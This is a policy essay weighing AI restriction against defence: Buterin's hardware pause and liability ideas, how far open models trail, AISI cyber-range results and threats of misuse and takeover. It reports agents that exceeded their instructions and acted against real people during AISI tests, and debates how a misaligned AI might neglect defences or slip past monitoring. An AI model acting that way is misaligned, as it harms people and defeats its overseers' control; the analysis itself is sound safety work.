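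Buterin doesn't want every model to be freely available either. EconoTimes reports that he wants many groups to have defensive AI tools, but has also proposed a "transparent sandbox", in which a model's weights would be physically split between countries so that no single organisation could easily control all of them. Such a model would be less open than one on a company's own servers, but control of it would be less concentrated. For the most dangerous models, he seems willing to decentralise control without widening access.

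### If there are only a few years

The criticism Buterin found most convincing came from people who work on AI safety. They told him that his programme would be fine if strong AI were fifty years away, but that AGI might arrive in three years and superintelligence three years after that. In that case, they argued, speeding up good technology wouldn't be enough, and governments would also have to slow down dangerous technology.

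The objection has become more pressing since then. In November 2026, after a report from the research group METR on how fast AI is speeding up AI research, Kokotajlo made an intelligence explosion in 2027 his baseline scenario. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Mowshowitz reports both forecasts in *AI #194*, but thinks people have revised their expectations too far and warns that things may still look mostly normal in 2029. Even by 2029, few cities could have installed air filters in most of their buildings.

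Buterin accepted the challenge and asked which regulation he would support if superintelligence were five years away. He was wary of rules tied to current technology. California's 2024 bill SB 1047, for example, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. He disagreed with the many critics who said it threatened open-source AI, because few models cost that much. But the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a model comparable to the best for a reported $6 million. He also thought militaries were the most likely to build a catastrophic superintelligence, and governments usually exempt them from safety rules.

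He therefore starts with *liability*, which lets courts make people pay for harm they cause with AI and doesn't require lawmakers to guess which designs will prove dangerous. He would place as much of it as possible on users, because they decide what an AI does. Companies would then want AI that follows their instructions closely, and developers would want to sell it to them. Because some users are anonymous or too poor to pay for a catastrophe, he would also accept holding developers and companies that run models as a service liable.

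Buterin's most unusual suggestion is to hold the owners of hacked equipment liable. If an AI broke into a company's servers and used them to cause a catastrophe, the company would owe compensation. This would give every owner of a computer or laboratory a reason to secure it, which is d/acc's aim. It could be hard on the rural hospitals that Kapoor and Narayanan want to help, because they have old systems and little money to replace them. Liability of any kind is also limited, because no company could pay for a global pandemic and nobody could sue after human extinction. Buterin acknowledges that liability wouldn't restrain armed forces.

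### A weekly signature

If Buterin became convinced that liability wasn't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years. They would keep this ability in reserve in case an AI close to superintelligence began to do things that could lead to disaster.

One version uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Manufacturers would put a small trusted chip in every piece of industrial AI hardware. Each week, the hardware would need new signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. If any of the three refused to sign, the hardware would stop. Consumer devices would be exempt.

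The same signatures would work for every device. The three bodies could publish them on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter, and anyone could use them. The bodies couldn't keep one data centre running without letting all the others run, so no government could quietly exempt its army. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose chips that need regular signatures, but they want to be able to disable chips that fall into the wrong hands. Buterin prefers equal limits on everyone. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has proposed that the United States race ahead and then force limits on China, which Buterin thinks would be risky.

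Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, they would make up for a 90% cut in compute in about two years and a 99% cut in about four. The cut would probably also slow progress in algorithms, because researchers need compute for their experiments. The pause Buterin has in mind is therefore short enough to be plausible, if the switch reaches enough chips.

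That condition would be hard to meet because chips made before the scheme began wouldn't need signatures. At least 90% of the world's computing power would have to come from new hardware before anyone could cut it by 90%. If superintelligence arrived in 2027, the switch wouldn't be ready. Any one of the three bodies holding the keys could also stop industrial AI everywhere, including AI that hospitals or software defenders relied on, so a government that wanted a pause would only need to win over or coerce one of them. AI might also undermine the signatures. Ishtiaque (2026) reports in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* that Buterin warned in October 2026 that advances in AI could weaken the cryptography that protects digital assets and private messages. If an AI could forge the three signatures, its operators could keep their chips running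 through a pause.

Buterin calls both liability and the hardware pause "temporary stopgaps". He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today, and the pause would not cover laptops. The time gained would be used to build defences against the ways an AI might take over. Secure software would make it harder to hack the world's computers, clean air and better vaccines would protect against an engineered plague, and tools such as Community Notes might help people resist manipulation. He thinks a year of work at wartime intensity could achieve as much as a century of complacent work, though he offers no calculation.

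He returned to the idea in December 2025, when the American senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres. Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call To Pause AI Data* reports that he preferred to build a "pause button" for later use, and to distinguish very large data centres from smaller systems. *Vitalik Buterin warnt* (Dobler, 2026) reports that by November 2026 he considered it hopeless to try to slow AI down. These views are compatible because a pause button doesn't require anyone to slow down today. But governments would still have to agree on who would control it, and make chip manufacturers install it years before it was needed.

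## How long a restriction can hold

The positions differ first on how long a restriction can hold. Buterin's hardware pause would last a year or two. Plan A calls for about a decade, and Scher and colleagues are prepared for several decades. Kapoor and Narayanan think that keeping a capability scarce gains a few months at most. The answers differ partly because the writers disagree and partly because they are considering different restrictions.

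### Two kinds of target

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner divides the aims of AI policy into two kinds. A *frontier target* concerns the most advanced systems of the day, whatever they can do. Examples are finding out how close the leading companies are to AGI and limiting how many companies are in the race. A *fixed-capability target* concerns a set level of ability, such as helping a novice hack the American power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage.

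The difference matters because training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, so few companies can do it, but once somebody has reached a given level, it gets cheaper for others to reach it. Toner asks readers to imagine that advances in nuclear technology kept reducing the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. At first, inspectors would only have to watch large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive each year and work less well. Nuclear technology hasn't developed like this, but she thinks AI has. She says that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

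The same person can judge that AI is governable in some cases and not in others. Toner accepts that AI could help terrorists cause a catastrophe, but rejects Hendrycks and colleagues' plan to keep the capability from them indefinitely. She considers export controls useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic as a way to limit who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. She also doubts that security features built into chips would stop terrorists, though she thinks they might help the US and China verify an agreement about advanced AI.

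Toner also suspects that some of the disagreement over nonproliferation comes from people not saying how long they want it to last. When she presses its supporters, many say they want to delay open releases by a year or two. They expect AI to advance so fast that longer controls would be irrelevant, and they worry at least as much about AI taking over as about terrorists. She doesn't much object to such a delay. She wants to use the time between when a dangerous capability first appears and when it becomes widely available, which she calls an *adaptation buffer*, and she favours limited restrictions that lengthen it.

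A danger can begin as a frontier target and become a fixed-capability one. Suppose that AI able to do AI research without humans at first requires the largest data centre in the world. Governments can then prevent it by watching the largest data centres. If a university's computers are enough ten years later, governments have the same problem as with the smallpox assistant. Preventing superintelligence is therefore a frontier target only for a while.

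### A hundred million dollars to one million

How quickly a fixed capability gets cheap can be worked out roughly. Suppose a model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million to train today, and the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years the cost is

$100 million ÷ r^t

It reaches $1 million when r^t equals 100, which happens after

t = ln(100) ÷ ln(r)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

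Estimates of *r* vary widely. Scher and colleagues use 3, a figure from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of progress in algorithms. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated about 6, and MIRI gave estimates of 16 and 60.

| Yearly fall in cost | Estimate | Time to reach $1 million | Time to reach $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6-fold | Epoch AI, December 2025 | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
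| 16-fold | MIRI, December 2025 | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, December 2025 | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

The highest rate is twenty times the lowest, but it shortens the time by a factor of less than four. A more expensive first model also makes little difference. If it cost $1 billion, the restriction would last about two years longer at the slowest rate and seven months longer at the fastest. Across these figures, a restriction that relies on training being expensive holds for between one year and about a decade, depending on how little money the people it has to stop have.

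The formula leaves out several things, most of which shorten the time. The estimates of *r* concern how much computing is needed, but computing also gets cheaper. If chips gave 40% more computing per dollar each year, the 4.2 years in the first row would shrink to 3.2. Progress also comes in jumps, as it did with the transformer, and Scher and colleagues warn that the next one might come with little notice. People can improve a model after its training, too. Toner mentions that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, without further training.

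In the other direction, the formula assumes that latecomers know the improved methods. The leading companies keep many of these methods secret, and a small group might not have anyone who could use them. Developing a model also costs more than the final training run, since developers pay for staff and failed experiments.

The largest omission is copying. A thief who steals the weights pays nothing for training, and neither does someone who downloads them legally.

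### How far open models trail

Researchers can measure how long a capability takes to become downloadable, at least for general ability. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which no model was clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. For January 2023 to October 2025, they had found an average of three months.

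The measured lag depends on what counts as "clearly better". The researchers recalculated the scores many times on random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead at least 5% of the time. When they instead required it to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. A cruder calculation gives a similar lag of about seven months, since open models trailed by 8 points on average and, according to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

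Epoch AI also gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Developers of open models seem to tune them harder to public tests, and the models do worse on private ones. Companies with closed models don't always release their best models, so the comparison leaves those out. *How far behind are open models?* compares the two kinds of test and finds that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may arise because private testers tend to use outside hosting services, which may run the open models badly.

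The fullest comparison for hacking is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in July 2026. The institute gave two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need a decade's experience in security. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. The institute also ran the models on simulated company networks, where they had to carry out a long attack by themselves. On one attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released the previous November. The lag was therefore four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months the institute had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

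AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. It also points out that GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps the institute had seen. These tests don't show how soon an open model would match those two.

In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That is at the upper end of AISI's range, but it isn't good evidence that the gap is widening again, because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests. The measurements suggest that Kapoor and Narayanan's "at most a few months" is slightly too short for hacking, though still much closer to the measured gap than the cost table is. There seems to be no comparable measurement for biology,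 and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests.

A model can also be well behind and still do harm. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, it never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in Chrome, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading American models did so 20 times. But Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack in one of its ten attempts, and the institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it a way in. Later in the year, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published these fixes but hadn't yet sent them to users, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. For someone with a fixed-capability target, what matters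 is when an open model becomes good enough for the attack, even if closed models are far ahead by then.

### Why the real delay is shorter than the cost curve

At the slowest rate in the table, the cost of a $100 million capability takes more than four years to fall to $1 million. But open models have been matching the best closed ones within four to seven months. Falling costs can't explain such a short lag, because *r* would have to be a million to turn $100 million into $1 million in four months.

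The explanation is that the people who get the capability didn't have to train it. A well-funded company trains a model and then gives away the weights. Falling costs help the company too, but it needs only a modest reduction. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5, and the two score within two points of each other on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh of the computing, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. A training run of that size is far beyond a terrorist group's means, but the group can download the model on the day it is released.

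After that, only the cost of running the model matters, and it can be very low. AISI estimated that a long attempt at one of its simulated attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a gaming computer matched the best models from no more than a year earlier.

A restriction on a fixed capability lasts until someone dangerous can afford to train a model with that capability, someone steals one, or someone who already has one publishes it, whichever happens first. At present, publication usually comes first, and the developer decides when it happens. When AISI wrote its comparison in July, Moonshot had announced that it would release Kimi K3's weights at the end of the month, and AISI planned to give the model the same tests as soon as the weights were public.

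This makes the delay much shorter than training costs alone would suggest, but it also means that the delay currently depends on the choices of a few companies, which governments can influence. The US government had done little about open models by August 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the government's voluntary reviews apparently didn't cover them. The Chinese government went further with the export ban it proposed in October. If the other leading Chinese developers followed Alibaba in withholding their weights, the lag in hacking ability should start to grow, and Epoch AI's index would probably show it within a year.

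The delay wouldn't grow to four years, though. As costs fall, poorer developers become able to train the model, and the delay ends once one of them is willing to publish it. A start-up with $10 million could train our $100 million model after about two years at the slowest rate of cost decline and seven months at the fastest. Governments would then have to stop that company as well, and soon many others like it. By working together, the American and Chinese governments could plausibly extend a delay from about six months to a year or two. A permanent ban would need the kind of surveillance that Toner describes in her uranium example.

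### Holding the frontier

The case for controlling the frontier starts with who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years. That was less than any one of the largest American cloud companies owned, and the Chinese share had been falling. Epoch AI figures quoted in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* indicate that US-based cloud companies own about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, or roughly 80%. A few governments could therefore regulate nearly all the computing power that frontier training needs.

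The ownership figures are fairly solid, since they rest largely on the sales of a few manufacturers, but they are a less reliable guide to who uses the chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes an estimate of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, which combines China's legal purchases and domestic production with smuggled chips and rented Western ones. A second ChinaTalk writer, who had not seen that figure, estimated how much computing Chinese AI companies need and got 2.8 million. He admits that his method involved a lot of guesswork and that the two estimates might agree only because their errors match. Renting is the least certain part. The analysis of cloud rental estimates that Chinese companies could be using anywhere between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. If the truth is near the top of that range, a treaty inspector who counts the chips a country owns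 will learn little about what its developers can train, although the owners of the rented chips would then mostly be companies that Washington can regulate.

A large data centre uses as much electricity as a power station produces, so it is hard to hide. The AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips depends partly on this. That estimate is the least firm of the figures for frontier control. Smuggling raises doubts about it, and it also assumes that both governments open their records, which nobody has tried.

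Even if the estimate is right, it is hard to say whether 98.5% is enough. If China has 2.7 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5% is about 40,000. At full speed, 40,000 H100s would take about seven hours to perform 10^24 FLOP, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow in any training run. The AI Futures Project accepts that gap because it thinks a hidden project of this size would need more than a decade to become dangerous. The US could hide far more than China at the same percentage, since 1.5% of the American cloud companies' 16 million is 240,000 chips, about the size of a frontier training cluster.

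Two findings would change this assessment most. A trial count, in which each government listed its own chips and compared the list with what the other's intelligence services had found, would show whether accounting for 98.5% of chips is realistic. And if a developer with a few thousand chips matched the leading companies through better algorithms rather than by copying their models, the hidden 1.5% would be much more worrying than the AI Futures Project believes. A restriction on the frontier would then be almost as hard to maintain as one on a fixed capability. If no small developer manages this in the next few years, despite strong commercial reasons to try, the argument for controlling the frontier gets stronger.

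Scher and colleagues expect an American pause to gain six months. They based this estimate on test scores from 2025, and later measurements support it reasonably well, since the leading open models are mostly Chinese and trail by about that much. Their estimate that a joint pause with China would gain a couple of years is harder to check.

The six-month figure is the time a Chinese company would need to reach the level at which American companies stopped. The delay to superintelligence could be longer, because it also depends on how fast Chinese developers would progress after catching up. Suppose American companies were two years from superintelligence when they paused. If the leading Chinese company took six months to catch up and then continued at the American pace, the pause would delay superintelligence by six months. If it continued at half that pace, because it had fewer chips and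 no better models to learn from, it would need another four years, and the delay would be two and a half years. Kokotajlo believes that Chinese developers copy a great deal from American ones, which favours the longer figure. The best evidence would come from a period when the leading American companies held back their newest models. If Chinese models improved as fast as before, six months would be about right.

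## Whether defence can keep pace, and against which threats

A delay of six months, or even two years, helps only if defenders can use the time. If governments can't delay a dangerous capability at all, defenders still may not be able to cope with it. Toner criticises opponents of nonproliferation because many of them argue that controls would be draconian and wouldn't work, but offer no alternative. If AI will soon help people carry out catastrophic attacks, she says, society still needs some other solution. Kapoor and Narayanan propose resilience. Their argument that nonproliferation gains a few months at most shows that resilience is urgent, but not that it would be enough.

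Whether defence is enough depends largely on the *offence-defence balance*, that is, whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more. The balance differs from one threat to another, and a new model can change it.

### What sets the balance

An attack for profit is worth making if

chance of success × gain > cost of the attempt

Suppose a criminal pays a skilled hacker $5,000 per target, and one attempt in twenty succeeds. Each success has to bring in more than $100,000, so he leaves small firms alone. If an AI model does the same work for $200, he needs only $4,000 per success, and a dentist's surgery becomes worth attacking. Better protection could raise that figure to $40,000 by cutting his success rate to one in two hundred, but the dentist and every other small firm would have to pay for it. A terrorist doesn't need to make a profit, so a lower cost mainly lets him afford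 more attempts.

Speed of repair matters because a flaw is dangerous from the day attackers can find it until the day the owner fixes it. Suppose 100,000 organisations have the same flaw, and in six months attackers will get a model that can exploit it. If half of the remaining unprotected organisations install the patch each month, about 1,600 are still exposed when the model arrives. If each halving takes six months instead, 50,000 are still exposed at that point, and getting down to 1,600 takes three years in total.

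Hendrycks and colleagues warn that some organisations can't install a patch at all. These organisations remain vulnerable however long the delay lasts, and an attacker can choose among them.

### Flaw-finding tools before AI

Programs that find software flaws automatically are older than language models. A *fuzzer*, for example, feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and records which ones make it crash. In their second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that such tools have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and that anyone could download them. Defenders paid for much of the tools' development and could use them better than attackers could, because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing. The tools ended up making software safer, and governments didn't need to restrict them.

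Kapoor and Narayanan admit that when the internet arrived, attackers briefly had a large advantage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think AI might again disrupt the balance between attackers and defenders.

This history is good evidence that defenders can benefit from a tool that finds flaws, but weaker evidence about a model that also carries out the attack. When a fuzzer finds a crash, a skilled person still has to work out whether an intruder could exploit the flaw. AI models can increasingly do that and much of the rest of the attack, so attackers need less skill than before, while defenders still need people to check and install patches.

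Defenders might stay ahead by always having better models than attackers. Toner has heard people argue that defences built with a GPT-6-level model could handle attacks by a GPT-5-level one, and she thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. For example, AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers used frontier models to look for mistakes in the set-up of their own research platform. But a better model protects only the organisations that use it, and AISI has more experts to act on the results than a school does.

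### Simulated attacks in 2026

The best public evidence about attackers comes from AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that models try to take over. The table shows how often each model completed the whole attack.

| Reported | Model | Simulated network | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones, a small company | 3 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
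| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy, a company with stronger security | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every run it finished |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is the 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model had completed it before April, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own once given access, but couldn't say how it would perform against good defences. The two networks in the May results, described in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber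 capability advancing?*, were also undefended.

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted route for an attacker. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, but its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two did. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took about 15 hours and cost $168, and the fastest run cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

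The conditions still favoured the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that the network had automated protection but no staff responding to alerts, and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI regards the results as a minimum, since a bigger budget or a human helper could improve them.

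Attackers seem able to get further by spending more on computing power. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released up to February 2026 and found that each tenfold increase in computing power for an attack brought roughly the same amount of extra progress, with no sign of levelling off. Each additional step therefore costs more than the one before.

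The tests show that attacking an unmonitored network has become cheap. They show much less about the balance between attack and defence, because only the attacker had an advanced model. In a more informative test, defenders would use a current model to secure and monitor a network, and attackers would then target it with an open-weight model from six months earlier. This is roughly the situation a well-run organisation faces, given how far open-weight models trail the leading ones.

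Organisations that change slowly are in a worse position. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the two models it tested that spring did considerably better than the trend. AISI says the trend is not a forecast, but if it continued, the tasks would become about 2.4 times as long over six months and about 200 times as long over the three years that a hospital might need to replace its computers.

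### Repair and weak targets in practice

The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days, but this target doesn't show how fast they actually do it. The limited evidence suggests that repair is the slow part, as Anthropic's partners found with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox used fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, so even a developer that writes a patch promptly can leave its users exposed.

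There is better evidence that many weak targets remain. In the year to August 2026, 88% of incidents at large British organisations began through one of four familiar routes, including deceptive emails and the misuse of real accounts, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, blamed years of neglected systems and a failure to adopt basic protections. Some energy companies still depend on equipment that was not designed to connect to the internet.

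The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and it received more reports of them in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Recent targets include the Canadian government, the European Commission and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Some of the rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI, and the British government hasn't said publicly which tools it thinks the attackers used against the department. Still, the rise means that what was a good reply to warnings about Mythos until the summer is now less reassuring. Sceptics could reply that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many hacking tests and that its release didn't lead to a catastrophe, which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* discusses.

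The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses, and that AI gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. One would expect this if cheaper attempts make more targets worth attacking. Because the weaknesses were already known, familiar protections should still work where organisations use them, at least against the attacks seen so far.

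Kapoor and Narayanan's argument therefore looks strongest for software such as Firefox, whose developers have good tools and can send out patches quickly. It looks weak for a hospital with old machines that nobody can patch. Haigh advises organisations to take such machines offline, keep tested backups and practise recovering from an attack, none of which requires the hospital to find a flaw before the attacker does.

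### From biological knowledge to laboratory work

AISI reports that AI models have far surpassed PhD-level experts on its biology test questions, on which the experts scored 38%. It also says that knowledge alone isn't enough to match the help a trained researcher could give in a laboratory.

Hong and colleagues directly measured how much AI helps novices with laboratory work in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They had 153 novices attempt a series of tasks, some with AI models and the others with only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the whole series, which was the trial's main outcome, compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%).

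The trial found no sign that AI made novices more likely to finish. But so few people finished in either group that the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. On a rough calculation, the result is compatible with AI raising the completion rate by up to six percentage points, which would nearly double it. The participants also used models from mid-2025, and several newer generations have been released since. Because the participants were novices, the trial also doesn't show how much AI helps a trained biologist, who already has the practical skills.

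Companies' own tests had suggested more cause for alarm. In 2025, OpenAI said that several of its biology evaluations indicated its models would soon be able to meaningfully help novices make known biological threats. Toner took this as a sign that the time for adaptation had already begun. The trial suggests that tests of a model can overstate how much it helps people in the laboratory. A larger trial with current models would show whether this is still true.

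In the meantime, defenders can act on the physical steps by screening DNA and tracking dangerous materials, as Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. If someone does release a pathogen, people can still limit its spread. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, developing drugs that work against many viruses, and building factories that can quickly increase vaccine production. She offers these as a sketch because she isn't a biosecurity expert.

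Buterin, in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), estimates how much several measures could achieve together. Cleaner air might cut the transmission of an airborne disease fourfold, telling people immediately that they are infected might cut it threefold, and strengthening the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together that is

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Someone with measles infects about 15 others in a population with no immunity. Cutting transmission 18-fold would bring that below one, so the outbreak would shrink. If cleaner air and quick warnings each only halved transmission, and nobody had the immune treatment, the total cut would be fourfold. A disease that normally spreads from each patient to three others would still die out, but each measles patient would infect nearly four people. These factors are guesses, and achieving them would mean equipping a large share of the world's buildings.

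There is less evidence that AI helps biological attackers than that it helps hackers. But a pandemic could kill far more people than most cyberattacks, and protecting a population takes longer than patching software. A government could therefore reasonably restrict AI's biological abilities on weaker evidence than it would demand for hacking, while paying for filters and screening that would be worth having anyway.

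### Misuse and loss of control

*Misuse* means that people use AI to do harm, such as hacking or bioterrorism. *Loss of control* means that AI systems act against people's wishes and people can't stop them. Two people who agree about how fast AI will spread may still choose different strategies because they disagree about which danger is greater.

Toner is fairly hopeful that society can adapt to misuse if it works hard at it, because people have long experience of powerful tools reaching bad actors. She is much less confident that adapting over time would help with machines more capable than humans, because people have no experience of them. She says her case against nonproliferation doesn't cover the risk of AI takeover. Even for misuse, she is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years.

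Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and wars that AI makes worse, though these might be terrible. A bank whose defences fail can improve them before the next attack, but they expect a takeover by misaligned AI to be permanent, so a defence that usually works isn't good enough for them. They call a halt "the only acceptable mitigation". Their draft treaty would also reduce misuse, but they wouldn't need so strict a halt if misuse were the only danger.

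### Whether people could block a takeover

Buterin thinks people could make an AI takeover much harder. He bases the defences in his d/acc essay on the assumptions that an AI would have to use hacking, a plague or persuasion, and that people can prepare for all three.

Buterin developed the argument in response to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 with engineered diseases. Buterin objects that, in this scenario, the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. If AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-best AI should be able to install air filters and virus sensors in buildings. Developers with very capable bug-finders could remove flaws from critical software before releasing it. People could resist manipulation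 with the help of an AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them.

He argues that an already powerful AI might not attack at all if the attack would probably fail in part, but he doesn't claim that humanity would win such a war easily. Even this deterrence has three preconditions. Some of the local authorities responsible for physical security must be independent of the AI. The AI must be unable to disable all their defences by hacking. And it must not control what people read and hear so completely that they see no need to defend themselves.

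Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replies that nobody in the scenario has worked out how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The best AIs would also develop the defences. If they were misaligned, they could work on impressive projects and neglect the ones that would stop them. He thinks even a trustworthy AI would probably lose if it were six months behind. He accepts that a real conflict would be messier than the scenario, and that slower progress would leave more time for defence.

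In the discussion that followed, Tom Davidson suggested that a company could check its AI by asking it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and getting a separate list from human experts. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, that would be some evidence against the AI. He also thought a six-month lead might not be decisive, because large physical projects take years. Kokotajlo doubted that the check would settle anything. He argued that outside experts could already list reforms that AI companies ought to make and haven't, and this hasn't produced a consensus that the companies are up to no good.

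Much of this disagreement depends on whether people would have at least one trustworthy AI nearly as capable as the one attacking them. If they did, Buterin's defences could plausibly make a takeover too risky to attempt. If all the best systems were misaligned, people would be relying on the attacker to build their defences. His list also includes only routes people have thought of, and a system much more capable than people might find others.

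Buterin himself says defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead. His strategy therefore also depends on whether AI can be governed, because something has to keep any developer from getting that far ahead. Besides spreading the technology more widely, he supports slowing superintelligence, probably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware.

### AI agents that exceeded their instructions

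In 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, reached outside computer systems without authorisation during tests at several organisations, including leading AI companies. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident at the institute in which its agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests, tightened the agents' internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. It had resumed most of its testing by October.

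These incidents show that telling an agent what to do doesn't reliably confine it to that task, and that even specialists in AI safety can fail to contain today's models. The versions available to the public may behave differently, because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. The incidents also don't show that the agents were trying to escape human control, since an agent can overstep its limits while pursuing the goal someone set for it.

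AISI's ordinary security monitoring raised the alarm. This is mildly encouraging about defence against current systems, but it isn't evidence about defence against a system capable enough to avoid the monitoring.

### Which threats suit which response

| Threat | What defence can do | What restriction can do | Plausible case for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking of well-maintained software | Developers find flaws with the same tools and send out patches quickly | Give developers a few months to patch first | Mainly defence |
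| Hacking of hospitals, schools and old infrastructure | Backups and disconnection limit the damage, but replacing old systems takes years | Delay cheap attacks, though probably not for long enough | Both |
| A pathogen made by novices | Screening makes production harder, and clean air and antivirals limit the spread | Keep biological help out of widely available models while evidence about it is thin | Both |
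| A pathogen made by a state | The same protections against its spread | Little, because a state can train or steal a model | Mainly defence |
| Present-day agents exceeding their instructions | Secure outside systems and monitor the agents | Limit what agents can reach during tests | Both |
| Takeover by AI far more capable than people | Possibly deter an attack, if people have a trustworthy AI of similar ability | Prevent or postpone the building of such systems, if governments can enforce it | Mainly restriction |

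## What each strategy demands of governments, and what it costs

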